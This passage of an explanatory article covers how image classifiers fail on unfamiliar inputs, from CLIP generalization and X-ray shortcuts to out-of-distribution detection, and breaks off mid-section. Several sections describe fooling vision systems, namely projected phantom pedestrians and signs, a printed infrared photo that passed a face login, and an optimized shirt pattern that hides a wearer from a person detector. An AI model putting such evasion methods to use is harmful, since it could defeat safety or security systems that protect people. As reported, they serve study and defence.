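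*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines whether a network needs training examples of the exact kind of picture it will be tested on. It compares CLIP networks trained on several mixtures of images. One mixture had almost only natural images. Another had many kinds of picture but left out the kind used in the test, so a network tested on sketches might have trained on paintings and clip art but no sketches. Two others included the tested kind for only some categories, such as sketches of dogs but not of cats.

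Networks trained on a variety of image types did better on unfamiliar pictures than networks trained on fewer types or on natural images alone. This helps to reconcile the two earlier experiments. Removing the drawings closest to the test pictures lowered CLIP's performance only slightly, because the model could still learn from other drawings. Removing nearly all the drawings lowered its performance much more. A designer who expects a cat recogniser to be used on cartoons should therefore include various kinds of artwork in the training set, but doesn't need a cartoon of every breed.

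### Naming a cat and saying whether it is real

Modern vision-language models also train on web images, and a user can ask them whether the cat in a picture is alive. A score on ImageNet-R does not measure how reliable the answer is, because "tabby" is the correct label for a plush tabby, a tabby cartoon and a tabby tattoo. A model can get a perfect score without being able to tell any of them from a live cat. If the task were to separate live cats from toys, with equal numbers of each, a model that called every one a live cat would be right only half the time. In an alarm meant to detect live cats in a larder, better recognition of toys as cats could cause more false alarms.

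The filters built by Mayilvahanan and colleagues are some evidence that CLIP's features distinguish drawings from photographs. At its ordinary setting, the filter for renditions correctly classified 93% of the renditions in a hand-labelled sample from ImageNet-R and 99% of the natural images in a sample of ImageNet photographs. However, it needed thousands of labelled examples, and it learned to separate pictures by texture. A filter for artwork also doesn't have to distinguish a photograph of a china cat from one of a live cat, because both are photographs.

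Altered pictures of real animals test a related ability, noticing when something familiar is slightly wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test of whether vision-language models count the legs in a picture or give the number they have learned to associate with the animal. The researchers added a leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals, giving 23 birds three legs and 68 mammals five, and asked the models to count the legs. Each picture came in three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels, for a total of 273 images.

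The models tested, which date from early 2025, averaged about 17% accuracy across seven groups of counting tasks, including this one. Most of their wrong answers were the usual number for the familiar thing. Newer models may do better.

To name a drawn cat in ImageNet-R, a model has to disregard how the picture differs from an ordinary cat, such as its flat colours or missing fur, but to count five legs on a dog in the leg-counting test, it has to report how the dog differs from an ordinary one. A model could therefore be excellent at recognising renditions and still overlook the seam or glass eyes that show a cat is a toy. The leg-counting test doesn't measure this directly, since it contains no toys and has no questions about whether the animal is real.

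A direct test would need pictures of a live tabby, a plush tabby, a statue, a drawing and a printed photograph, all with similar poses and backgrounds. The model would have to classify each picture twice, once by what it depicts and once by whether a live animal is present. Scores for the second task would have to count toys mistaken for animals separately from animals mistaken for toys, because how serious each error is depends on the use.

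A printed photograph would probably be the hardest case. When the print fills the camera's view, the resulting image can be almost identical to a photograph of the animal itself, and only a paper edge, a frame or a reflection would show that no cat was there.

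## Printed pictures taken for the things they show

A photograph of a T-shirt with a cat printed on it can reasonably be labelled "cat" or "not cat", depending on what the label is used for. Someone who searches a photo library for "cat" may well be looking for the shirt, so a program that leaves it out has made a mistake. A camera-controlled cat flap makes the opposite mistake if it opens when a visitor in the same shirt kneels in front of it, because no cat is there. In both cases, the same classifier could be given the same pixels and report the same confidence, say 0.95.

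Raising the confidence threshold won't help the flap's owner much. If the print scores 0.95 and the family's cat scores between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the light, a threshold that keeps out the print will also lock out the cat on some evenings. Many electronic cat flaps avoid the problem by reading a microchip under the cat's skin.

### What the labels record

When a training set gives each picture a single category, the label can't record that a cat in the picture is printed on something. ImageNet has a category for T-shirts and jerseys and several for cats, so its label for a photo of a cat printed on a T-shirt would name either the shirt or the cat.

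Object detectors name each thing they find and draw a box around it. The image collections used to train them often have a rule for labelling depictions, but the rules differ. Annotators for PASCAL VOC, for years a standard collection of everyday photographs, were instructed to label objects on posters and signs if the picture was photorealistic, but to leave out cartoons and symbols. So a detector that draws a box around a person on a photorealistic poster is correct according to those labels.

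Google's Open Images collection records both what an object shows and whether it is only a likeness. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) describes a mark called "Depiction" that annotators can add to a box, so a bust can be labelled "person" and also marked as a likeness. Annotators set the mark on 5.45% of the boxes in the training set. A programmer building a cat flap can use it to treat every marked cat as "not a cat", while one building a photo search can ignore it.

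For *CityPersons*, a collection of European street scenes made for detecting pedestrians, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) asked annotators to search each picture for "fake humans", such as people on posters, statues, mannequins and reflections, and to mark them as regions to ignore. The training program does not use these regions as background examples, and the scoring does not count a detection there as a mistake. A detector trained this way therefore gets no example that would correct it for reporting a person on a poster.

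In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) labelled depictions and reflections of people as a separate class. When their best detector was set to produce 0.3 false positives per image, clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things it mistook for pedestrians. The researchers counted these as errors because they were considering detectors for use in cars, but they noted that depictions and reflections could easily be excluded from the errors, since they were already labelled. The same detector would then get a better score.

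The use also determines which kind of error matters more. According to Braun and colleagues, a system that assists a driver can miss about one pedestrian in ten as long as it almost never gives a false alarm, because the driver is watching too. A self-driving car has no driver watching, so it has to miss far fewer. For a school camera that looks for weapons, the question is whether a gun on a film poster should count as a gun, as it was with the cat on the shirt.

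### The leopard-print sofa

In 2015, the programmer Artem Khurshudov tested CaffeNet, a freely available network very similar to the Toronto network of 2012, on a photograph of a leopard-print sofa. CaffeNet labelled the photograph "jaguar", although ImageNet has a category for sofas, called "studio couch". He got no better results from the recognition services of Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, though he admitted turning the sofa on its side for some of them.

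Khurshudov thought the network was using a rule that had worked well in training. Jaguars, leopards and cheetahs can take up almost any pose, so their outlines vary a lot, but their coats are easy to tell apart. A jaguar has large rings of spots with a small spot inside, a leopard has smaller rings, and a cheetah has plain spots. A network can distinguish the three by collecting matches for these patterns from anywhere in the picture. Spotted furniture was too rare in the training set for this rule to cause many errors. In his example, a program trained on 99 leopards and one sofa could always answer "leopard" and be wrong only 1% of the time.

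He tested only one sofa, so his result does not show how common the error is. The later experiments on texture bias, such as the one that used a cat with elephant skin, found similar mistakes in many more pictures.

The sofa also differs from the cat on the T-shirt because its fabric shows a pattern and no animal, so "jaguar" is wrong for almost any purpose. A printed photograph of a cat has the outline as well as the fur, so the two-feature cat classifier could not tell it from a live cat, just as it could not tell a plush cat from a live one. A network that relies more on shape should make fewer mistakes about sofas, but it still needs some other clue, such as the folds of the cloth, to tell a good print from a live cat.

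### The face on the bus in Ningbo

In November 2018, a large street screen in Ningbo, China, showed the face of Dong Mingzhu, chair of the air conditioner maker Gree Electric Appliances, with a notice that she had crossed on a red light. She wasn't there, and a surveillance camera had captured her face from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus, Li reported in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking*.

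The screen belonged to a system for shaming jaywalkers. Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018) reports that by June of that year, cameras at six intersections in Ningbo had recorded more than 7,800 cases of people crossing on red on foot or in non-motor vehicles, and that the city displayed part of each offender's name and identity number. We can't tell from this count how many of the records were correct.

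A system like this has to find a face, match it with an identity photograph and connect it with someone crossing on red. A face in an advertisement is easy to find and match because it is usually sharp, evenly lit and turned towards the viewer. The third step may not have prevented the mistake either. Traffic normally drives over a pedestrian crossing while pedestrians have a red light, so a face on the side of a bus tends to cross when crossing on foot is an offence.

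The system may also have matched the face to the wrong person, since the screen gave the surname as "Ju" rather than "Dong". Biometric Update's *Facial recognition system in China mistakes bus ad for jaywalker* takes this as a sign that the system mistook Dong for someone else. Miller (2018), in *Chinese Facial Recognition System Confuses Bus Ad For Jaywalker*, treats it as a misspelling. If the match was false, the system may have briefly recorded an offence against someone named Ju.

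Ningbo's traffic police admitted the mistake on Weibo and deleted the record. Li wrote that the police would completely upgrade the system to reduce false recognition, but Tang (2018), in Caixin Global, and Identity Week's *Chinese state facial recognition wrongly shames businesswoman* reported that they had already done so. None of these reports describes the upgrade. The police may have added a check for living people or set the system to skip faces on vehicles. They may also have only required a closer match, which would do little to prevent the system from matching a sharp portrait.

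### Pedestrians and stop signs that were only pictures

A driver-assistance system warns the driver, brakes or steers, while the driver remains responsible for the car. In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues published experiments on two such systems in *Phantom of the ADAS*: the Mobileye 630, which gives warnings, and Tesla's Model X, tested with two generations of its hardware.

The researchers projected a picture of a person onto a closed road. A Model X travelling at 18 miles per hour detected it as a pedestrian and slowed to 14. In another test, the car stopped in the middle of the road because a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a screen. The Mobileye device gave notifications for road signs that were only projections or images on a screen.

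Similar errors occur without anyone trying to cause them. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a Tesla mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light, and an object detector labeling people pictured on a billboard as pedestrians.

The Model X in the 2020 experiments also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing standing on the road. Ben-Gurion University (2020) reported that the researchers believed the car followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacted to the camera alone. This is their guess about Tesla's software, but such a policy would make sense. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, and p is the probability that the person is real, the car should brake whenever 1,000p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.1%. Needless braking can also hurt people, because the car behind may run into the one that stops. If hitting the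 person is only 50 times as bad, the car should brake when p is above about 2%.

A depth sensor is little help with road signs, even if the car relies on it, because a real stop sign is also a flat picture. Drivers obey the sign because of where the authorities have put it. They must stop when a school crossing guard holds one up, but not when they are following a lorry with a real stop sign lying on the back.

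The 2020 results are for old hardware and software, and carmakers have since taken different approaches to measuring distance. Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and relies on cameras to estimate distance. Waymo's driverless taxis combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

In March 2025, the video maker Mark Rober built a polystyrene wall across a road and covered it with a picture of the road ahead. A Tesla Model Y on Autopilot drove through the wall, while a car with lidar stopped. Kyle Paul, another video maker, repeated the test with Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software. His older Model Y did not stop by itself, but a newer Cybertruck did. Neither video was a controlled experiment, and the staged runs were too few to estimate an error rate. But they show that a picture can cause a car to miss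 an obstacle, as well as to brake for one that isn't there.

### Depth, infrared and context

Two cameras side by side can show whether a face is flat, because a near point shifts more between their pictures than a far one does. The shift in pixels is f × b / Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the cameras and Z is the distance to the point. Suppose f is 1,000 and b is 10 centimetres. If a person's nose is 1 metre away and her ears are 1.1 metres away, the nose shifts by 100 pixels and the ears by 91. On a print facing the cameras, all points shift by the same amount.

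At 20 metres, the nose shifts by 5 pixels and the ears by 4.975. The difference has fallen from 9 pixels to a fortieth of a pixel, which is too small to measure reliably. Checking depth is therefore practical for a phone but much less so for a street camera. In the discussion that Miller started about Ningbo, John Honovich of IPVM, a firm that tests surveillance equipment, said that checking for a living person is hard when a system has to capture faces over a large area.

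A single moving camera provides the same kind of information over time, so a car can use its own movement to check that an apparent pedestrian is not flat. Toys, statues and mannequins would also pass this check, because they aren't flat.

A thermal camera measures heat, so it can tell a live cat from a china one at room temperature. It is less useful for a picture on a T-shirt, because the wearer warms the cloth. Many phones and laptops instead use near-infrared light, which is just beyond what people can see, to recognize faces. Screens give out almost none of it, so a face displayed on a tablet doesn't show up. But paper reflects it, and in 2017 the German security firm SySS got past the face login on some Windows computers with a printed infrared photograph of the owner.

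An object's surroundings are another clue. Nassi and colleagues built a check for road signs that uses them and needs no sensor besides the camera. Four small networks each receive different information about a detected sign: its surroundings with the sign blanked out, its surface, its brightness, and the movement between video frames, as an indication of depth. A fifth network combines their outputs. At a setting that rejected no real signs in the test, the combination detected 99.4% of the projected ones, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task.

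These results come from a narrow range of pictures. The real signs came from night drives through city streets, and the projected ones from nine surfaces. The researchers used 80% of the pictures for training and the rest for testing, so the 99.4% applies to new pictures of the same kind. It does not cover pedestrians, or printed signs in daylight. Unlike projections, which sunlight washes out, posters are easier to see in sunlight.

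The perfect score on real signs doesn't rule out errors. The test set had 5,108 pictures in all, and even with no mistakes on that many, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 1,700. A large fleet of cars passes millions of signs, and a car that ignores a real stop sign is more dangerous than one that obeys a false one.

A rule to ignore every face inside the outline of a bus could have prevented the mistake in Ningbo, but the system would then also have ignored people who step out in front of a bus. The system could instead require a whole body on the crossing, but some advertisements show full-length figures. An employee who checked each picture before it went on the screen would probably have noticed the bus.

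### Liveness checks and their tests

Liveness detection checks that the face in front of a camera belongs to a living person who is present. Banks and phone makers use it to stop people from logging in with someone else's photograph. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn her head, while a passive check only analyses the picture or video.

The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, calls the use of a photograph, screen or mask a presentation attack. Testers report the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine and the share of genuine attempts that it rejects as attacks. If the system accepts three of 300 attempts with printed faces, the first rate is 1%. If it rejects 20 of 1,000 attempts by real users, the second is 2%. A maker can usually lower one rate by changing the threshold, but doing so raises the other, so judging a system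 requires both.

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. For example, a system that accepts 30% of masks but no prints or screens has an average of 10% if testers try each type equally often. The standard specifies how to test and report the results, but buyers and certification schemes decide what rate is acceptable. Companies can also enter their products in government tests, such as the US programme RIVR, which has a track for presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update.

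The error rates apply only to the materials the testers tried. A new kind of mask is an out-of-distribution input for the liveness check, so a perfect result on paper prints doesn't show that the check will detect it. In the usual login test, one person is close to the camera and wants the system to recognise her. A street camera has no way to get a passer-by to turn her head, and the advertisement in Ningbo wasn't meant to fool one.

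### A shirt that hides a person

In 2026, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert presented a shirt whose print has the opposite effect, making a detector miss a real person. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of Weckert's camera while the detector drew a green box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

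The shirt has blurred patches of green and pink that don't depict anything. Weckert developed the pattern with YOLO, a popular family of free object detectors. He started with a random pattern, checked how confident the detector was that it showed a person, and repeatedly changed it to lower that confidence. The network's weights stayed fixed while the picture changed, as with the cat with elephant skin.

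Weckert, quoted in PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, attributes the shirt's effect to its strong colours, which produce large responses in the network's early layers, and its overlapping shapes, which break up the outline of the body. This is plausible, but PetaPixel describes no experiment that separates the two effects. He also claims that the shirt registers as "nothing at all" to an AI model, which is too broad because he developed and tested it on one family of detectors.

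Weckert designed the shirt in response to cameras the Berlin police had installed at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station. The cameras can detect people and objects, and he worries that the police will use them to find homeless people lying on the ground. He told Koebler that he can't claim the shirt works there, because he doesn't know what software the cameras use. He also expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO. Koebler adds that many earlier such designs no longer work because the surveillance software has improved.

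Koebler's demonstration shows that the shirt can work, but not how often. Neither article gives a success rate or results for different distances, lighting and body positions. Koebler also held the shirt up in front of himself, which keeps the pattern flatter than wearing it would. Neither article reports a test on a car's pedestrian detector, where failing to detect the wearer would be far more dangerous than on a police camera.

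## Chest X-ray classifiers in new hospitals and on photographs of cats

A chest X-ray classifier often works less well in a new hospital than its test score suggests, because it can use small differences in how hospitals take and store X-rays as shortcuts. It can also give a diagnosis for a picture that isn't an X-ray. In 2020, researchers reported that networks trained to detect Covid-19 had labelled photographs of cats and dogs as Covid-19, with high confidence.

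### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. This kind of test is called external validation. An internal test also uses X-rays that were left out of training, but they come from the same hospitals as the training set.

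The study covered 158,323 chest X-rays taken from the front or back. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120 of them, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York 42,396, and a network of hospitals in Indiana 3,807. The labels came from radiologists' reports. People read the reports to label the Indiana X-rays, while programs extracted the labels for the other two sets.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

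| Trained on X-rays from | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and at Mount Sinai each did clearly worse at the other hospital. Neither showed a clear drop in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had pneumonia, so a moderate drop would have been hard to detect. The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 at those hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana.

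The network scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital's X-rays separately. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so the network could rank many pairs of X-rays correctly just by recognising the hospital.

Suppose hospitals A and B each send 100 X-rays, and 40 of A's patients have pneumonia but only two of B's do. A program ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from A the same high score and every X-ray from B the same low score. Of the 42 × 158 = 6,636 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, the program scores the sick patient higher in 3,920, lower in 120 and the same in 2,596. Its AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly with ties counted as half, is 0.79. Zech and colleagues tried the same rule on their mixed test set and got an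 AUC of 0.861.

The network scored 0.815 in Indiana, slightly higher than it scored within either of the hospitals it trained on. Its ability to detect pneumonia therefore doesn't seem to have declined in Indiana, and the internal test had overstated that ability.

The difference would matter a lot to a hospital using the network for screening. On the mixed test set, the network could find 95% of pneumonia cases with false alarms on 29% of the other X-rays. To find 38 of the 39 cases in Indiana, it had to raise false alarms on 77% of the others there.

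### Markers, scanners and unequal rates

A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network solely to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians put in a corner of the picture to show left or right. Cropping out the marker would probably not hide the hospital. When the researchers divided the network's view of each NIH X-ray into 49 areas, an average of 36 were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. These areas aren't fully independent, because a network's later layers combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture. But the result suggests that the clues are spread across much of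 the picture, perhaps because hospitals process or compress their images differently.

Training a classifier for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network learned to distinguish portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

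A network that can recognise a hospital may not use that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two large hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
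|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the rates moved apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. Someone choosing by internal score would have picked the network that scored 0.899, which had the lowest score of the five in Indiana. With only 39 cases, the exact order in Indiana could be due to chance, but all four networks trained on unequal rates did significantly worse there than on their internal tests.

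An internal test can't reveal this shortcut because a random split gives the test set the same connection between hospital and disease as the training set. Using that connection improves the network's score on both sets. The two-feature cat classifier had the same problem with fur, because every test cat was furry. More test X-rays from the same hospitals would only make the estimate of the inflated score more precise.

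Some of the gap between Mount Sinai and the other hospitals came from labelling. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals. Many of its patients were also too ill to go to the radiology department. The network can use either difference to predict the labels, since training rewards it for matching them, whatever the reason for them.

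### Covid-19 classifiers trained on two collections

In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, many groups published X-ray classifiers for the disease. Few hospitals had shared X-rays of Covid patients, so the groups often took positive examples from one collection and negative examples from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained classifiers the same way to find out what such classifiers learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

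Their first dataset combined 408 X-rays from Covid patients, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. A network could get a perfect score on any internal test by learning to tell the two collections apart, without learning anything about Covid.

The researchers then tested their networks, which lost half of their predictive performance, on a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain. It also combined two collections, but both came from the same region and the same research team had published them, so the networks should have had fewer differences to exploit. Even so, networks trained on the Spanish X-rays did well on new ones from the same dataset and poorly on the first dataset.

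DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Simpler networks, which might have been less able to learn shortcuts, showed the same drop. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive may have had normal-looking lungs. The drop remained when the researchers counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid.

The researchers mapped the pixels in an X-ray that most influenced the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. To test whether such details affected the answer, the researchers edited some X-rays. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

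| Change to one X-ray | Change in score | Effect on the odds of Covid |
|---|---|---|
| Covid patient given the other picture's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Patient without Covid given the other picture's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million |
| Shoulders moved to the top of the picture | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

The logistic function turns this score into a confidence, so adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the first case, none of the random patches lowered the score as much as the marker did. In each of the others, only about four in 1,000 raised it as much as the marker did. These figures come from individual pictures, so they show that a marker can determine the answer but not how often it does.

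The shortcuts appeared in more than one network. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team trained and examined hundreds of networks, because random choices during training can produce different results from the same instructions.

Patients' ages provided another shortcut. UCSC OSPO's *Data Leakage in Applied ML* (2024) describes a student project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that reproduced a published Covid classifier and got 92% accuracy. The Covid X-rays showed adults, while the normal and pneumonia X-rays showed children. When all the X-rays showed adults, accuracy was 51%. The new collections may have differed in more than the patients' ages, but in the original version a network could identify the Covid X-rays just by telling adults' chests from children's.

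### When an outside test isn't enough

External validation can reveal shortcuts that work in one hospital and fail in another, but it can miss those that work in both. Suppose men make up 60% of Covid patients and 45% of other patients in each of two hospitals. A network that can tell a man's chest from a woman's can use this difference to help identify Covid patients in both hospitals, so the shortcut will raise its external score too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from hospitals outside the training set, as well as whether the X-ray beam passed through the body from front to back or back to front.

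They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of Covid, because half of it was lost in new hospitals and shortcuts that work everywhere may account for some of the rest. This inference is reasonable, but they didn't directly measure how much those shortcuts contributed. They also had evidence that networks can learn real signs. When they trained a different kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, it changed the markers but also made the lungs cloudier, as Covid does.

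Some shortcuts come from medical practice. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A classifier that relies on the tube could do well at many hospitals, but it would miss patients who haven't been treated yet and need it most.

### Covid in photographs of cats

In June 2020, Improbable Research's *Dead Salmon Spirit* drew attention to a paper called "Can Your AI Differentiate Cats from Covid-19?", by Ankur Mallick and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A day later, one of the researchers wrote that they had retracted the paper, without giving a reason, and that they had not presented it at the workshop named on its first page.

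*Cats Cured of Covid*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that researchers gave their Covid classifiers 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. An ordinary network labelled about 2,500 of them as Covid, and the researchers' new method labelled about 1,000 as Covid with high confidence. The photographs were probably the ones of shelter animals from Kaggle's Dogs vs. Cats contest, which also supplied 25,000 for training.

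Skepchick's *Artificial Intelligence, Racism, Cats, and COVID-19* gives a more dramatic version, in which a classifier labelled cats as Covid with 100% confidence and the improved one did so with only 51%. These figures may describe a single example. Skepchick also says the researchers tested someone else's program for analysing CT scans, but a later paper by the same team describes X-ray classifiers.

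In that paper, *Probabilistic Neighbourhood Component Analysis* (2020), Mallick, Dwivedi and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kept its internal features and fitted only a new last layer. They had just 275 X-rays with Covid and 76 without. The ordinary network was right on 80% of X-rays from the same source, but always answering "Covid" would have been right on 78%.

On X-rays from another source, 58 with Covid and 127 without, the ordinary network scored 37% and none of the five methods scored above 44%. Labelling every X-ray "no Covid" would have scored 69%. Since nearly four in five training examples were positive, the networks had probably learned to label images "Covid" too readily. This may also help explain the results on the cat photographs, although a network that labelled every image "Covid" would have been wrong about all 25,000.

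A commenter on the Skepchick post objected that the cat test was unfair because nobody would use a Covid classifier on cats. In the later paper, the researchers used X-rays of shoulders and hands instead, which a hospital could plausibly send to the wrong program. The ordinary network again classified many of them with high confidence, far more than the new method did.

### Why a classifier can't answer "neither"

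A classifier with several categories turns its scores into confidences the way CLIP does for captions, so the confidences always add up to 1, even when the image fits none of the categories. If a cat photograph gets a score of 1 for Covid and −2 for no Covid, the confidence in Covid is 0.95. Scores of −50 and −53 would give the same 0.95, because only the difference between the scores matters.

A classifier with two categories always gives one of them a confidence of at least 0.5, even when the image is a photograph of a cat. A Covid classifier can be right about the cat by accident, because "no Covid" is true of it. A classifier that has to choose between pneumonia and a collapsed lung has no correct answer available.

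Comparing a picture directly with the training examples doesn't solve this by itself. One method that Mallick and colleagues tested gives each training X-ray a vote that shrinks as its distance from the new picture grows. The program raises e to the power of minus the squared distance, then divides by the total of all the votes. If one Covid X-ray is at a squared distance of 1 and one normal X-ray is at 4, the new picture gets a confidence of 0.95 for Covid. For a cat photograph at squared distances of 100 and 103 from the same X-rays, both votes are tiny, but dividing by their total again gives a confidence of 0.95 for Covid.

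The researchers' new method averages the predictions of many versions of the network, each with different weights. The versions give fairly similar predictions for pictures like the training examples. If some versions place a strange picture nearer to Covid and others place it nearer to normal, the combined confidence moves towards 0.5. The method reduces the number of confident mistakes, but the classifier can still answer only Covid or normal.

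### Confidence from image borders

A network can be just as confident when most of a familiar picture is missing. Brandon Carter of MIT and colleagues covered more and more of each photograph until they were left with the smallest piece that still got a confident answer. According to MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, networks trained on CIFAR-10 remained confident with 95% of the picture gone, even though the remaining pixels looked meaningless to people. One classifier was over 90% confident based mainly on the borders of pictures, with little of the object itself.

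The researchers call this overinterpretation. Like the corner markers on X-rays, borders can be useful evidence within a dataset, for example if photographs of ships usually have water along the bottom edge and photographs of aeroplanes have sky along the top. The same pattern holds in the test set, so relying on borders doesn't lower accuracy there.

A network that can classify a ship photograph from the water alone may still use both the ship and the water when it gets the whole photograph, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks ignore the object. But their confident answers do make it risky to treat high confidence as a sign that the object is in the picture.

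### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

A separate rule can stop a classifier from labelling every picture by rejecting some of them. The simplest rule rejects a picture if the classifier's highest confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.9. Another rejects pictures that are too far from the training examples, measured in the network's internal features, the numbers that its last layer uses to calculate the scores. Either way, the program passes rejected pictures to a person.

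A made-up pneumonia classifier with only two internal features shows the difference. In its training data, the healthy X-rays are centred on (2, 0) and those with pneumonia on (6, 0). In both groups, the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second. The score for pneumonia is four times the first feature minus 16, so the second feature does not affect the answer.

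To calculate the distance between a picture and the centre of a group, the program finds the difference in each feature and divides it by that feature's standard deviation. It then squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. A cat photograph at (7, 4) differs from the centre of the pneumonia group by 1 and 4, which become 1 and 8 after division, so the distance is the square root of 65, or about 8.1. The program assigns the picture to whichever group is closer.

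| Picture | Features | Answer | Confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray of a healthy patient | 2.5, 0.2 | Healthy | 0.998 | 0.6 |
| Unclear X-ray from the same hospital | 4.1, 0 | Pneumonia | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| Photograph of a cat | 7, 4 | Pneumonia | Over 0.999 | 8.1 |
| Healthy patient on another scanner | 5, 0.3 | Pneumonia | 0.98 | 1.2 |

A confidence threshold of 0.9 accepts the cat and rejects only the unclear X-ray, which is a normal input for this classifier. A distance threshold of 3 rejects the cat, but if the features follow bell curves, it rejects only about 1% of the hospital's own X-rays.

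Neither rule rejects the healthy patient's X-ray from another scanner, although the program classifies it incorrectly. The new scanner shifted the first feature, which put the X-ray close to the pneumonia group. To reject it, the hospital would have to lower the distance threshold below 1.2, and the program would then also reject about half of the hospital's own X-rays.

### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

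Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no threshold can repair these rules. Low confidence means that the classifier can't decide between its categories, and a long distance means that a picture has unusual internal features. Neither means that the picture comes from a different source. A photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse may get low confidence because two labels fit, even though such photographs are common in the training set.

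Their experiments with 14 networks trained on ImageNet show how many errors the confusion can cause. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, confidence-based rules also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar pictures, on average. At these rates, a user who submitted 1,000 ordinary pictures and 100 unfamiliar ones would have 50 of the ordinary pictures rejected and get confident answers for more than 60 of the unfamiliar ones.

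Distance can also fail, because training doesn't require a network to learn features that don't help with its task. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Nothing in training required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. The distance rule in the made-up pneumonia classifier caught the cat only because the network happened to have a second feature for which the cat had an unusual value.

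Even when a network has useful features, the distance rule doesn't single them out. The researchers improved the rule by more than ten percentage points, on average, by keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar pictures from a particular unfamiliar collection. However, the directions that helped with one collection made detection worse on others, so choosing them would require knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar picture to expect.

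Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

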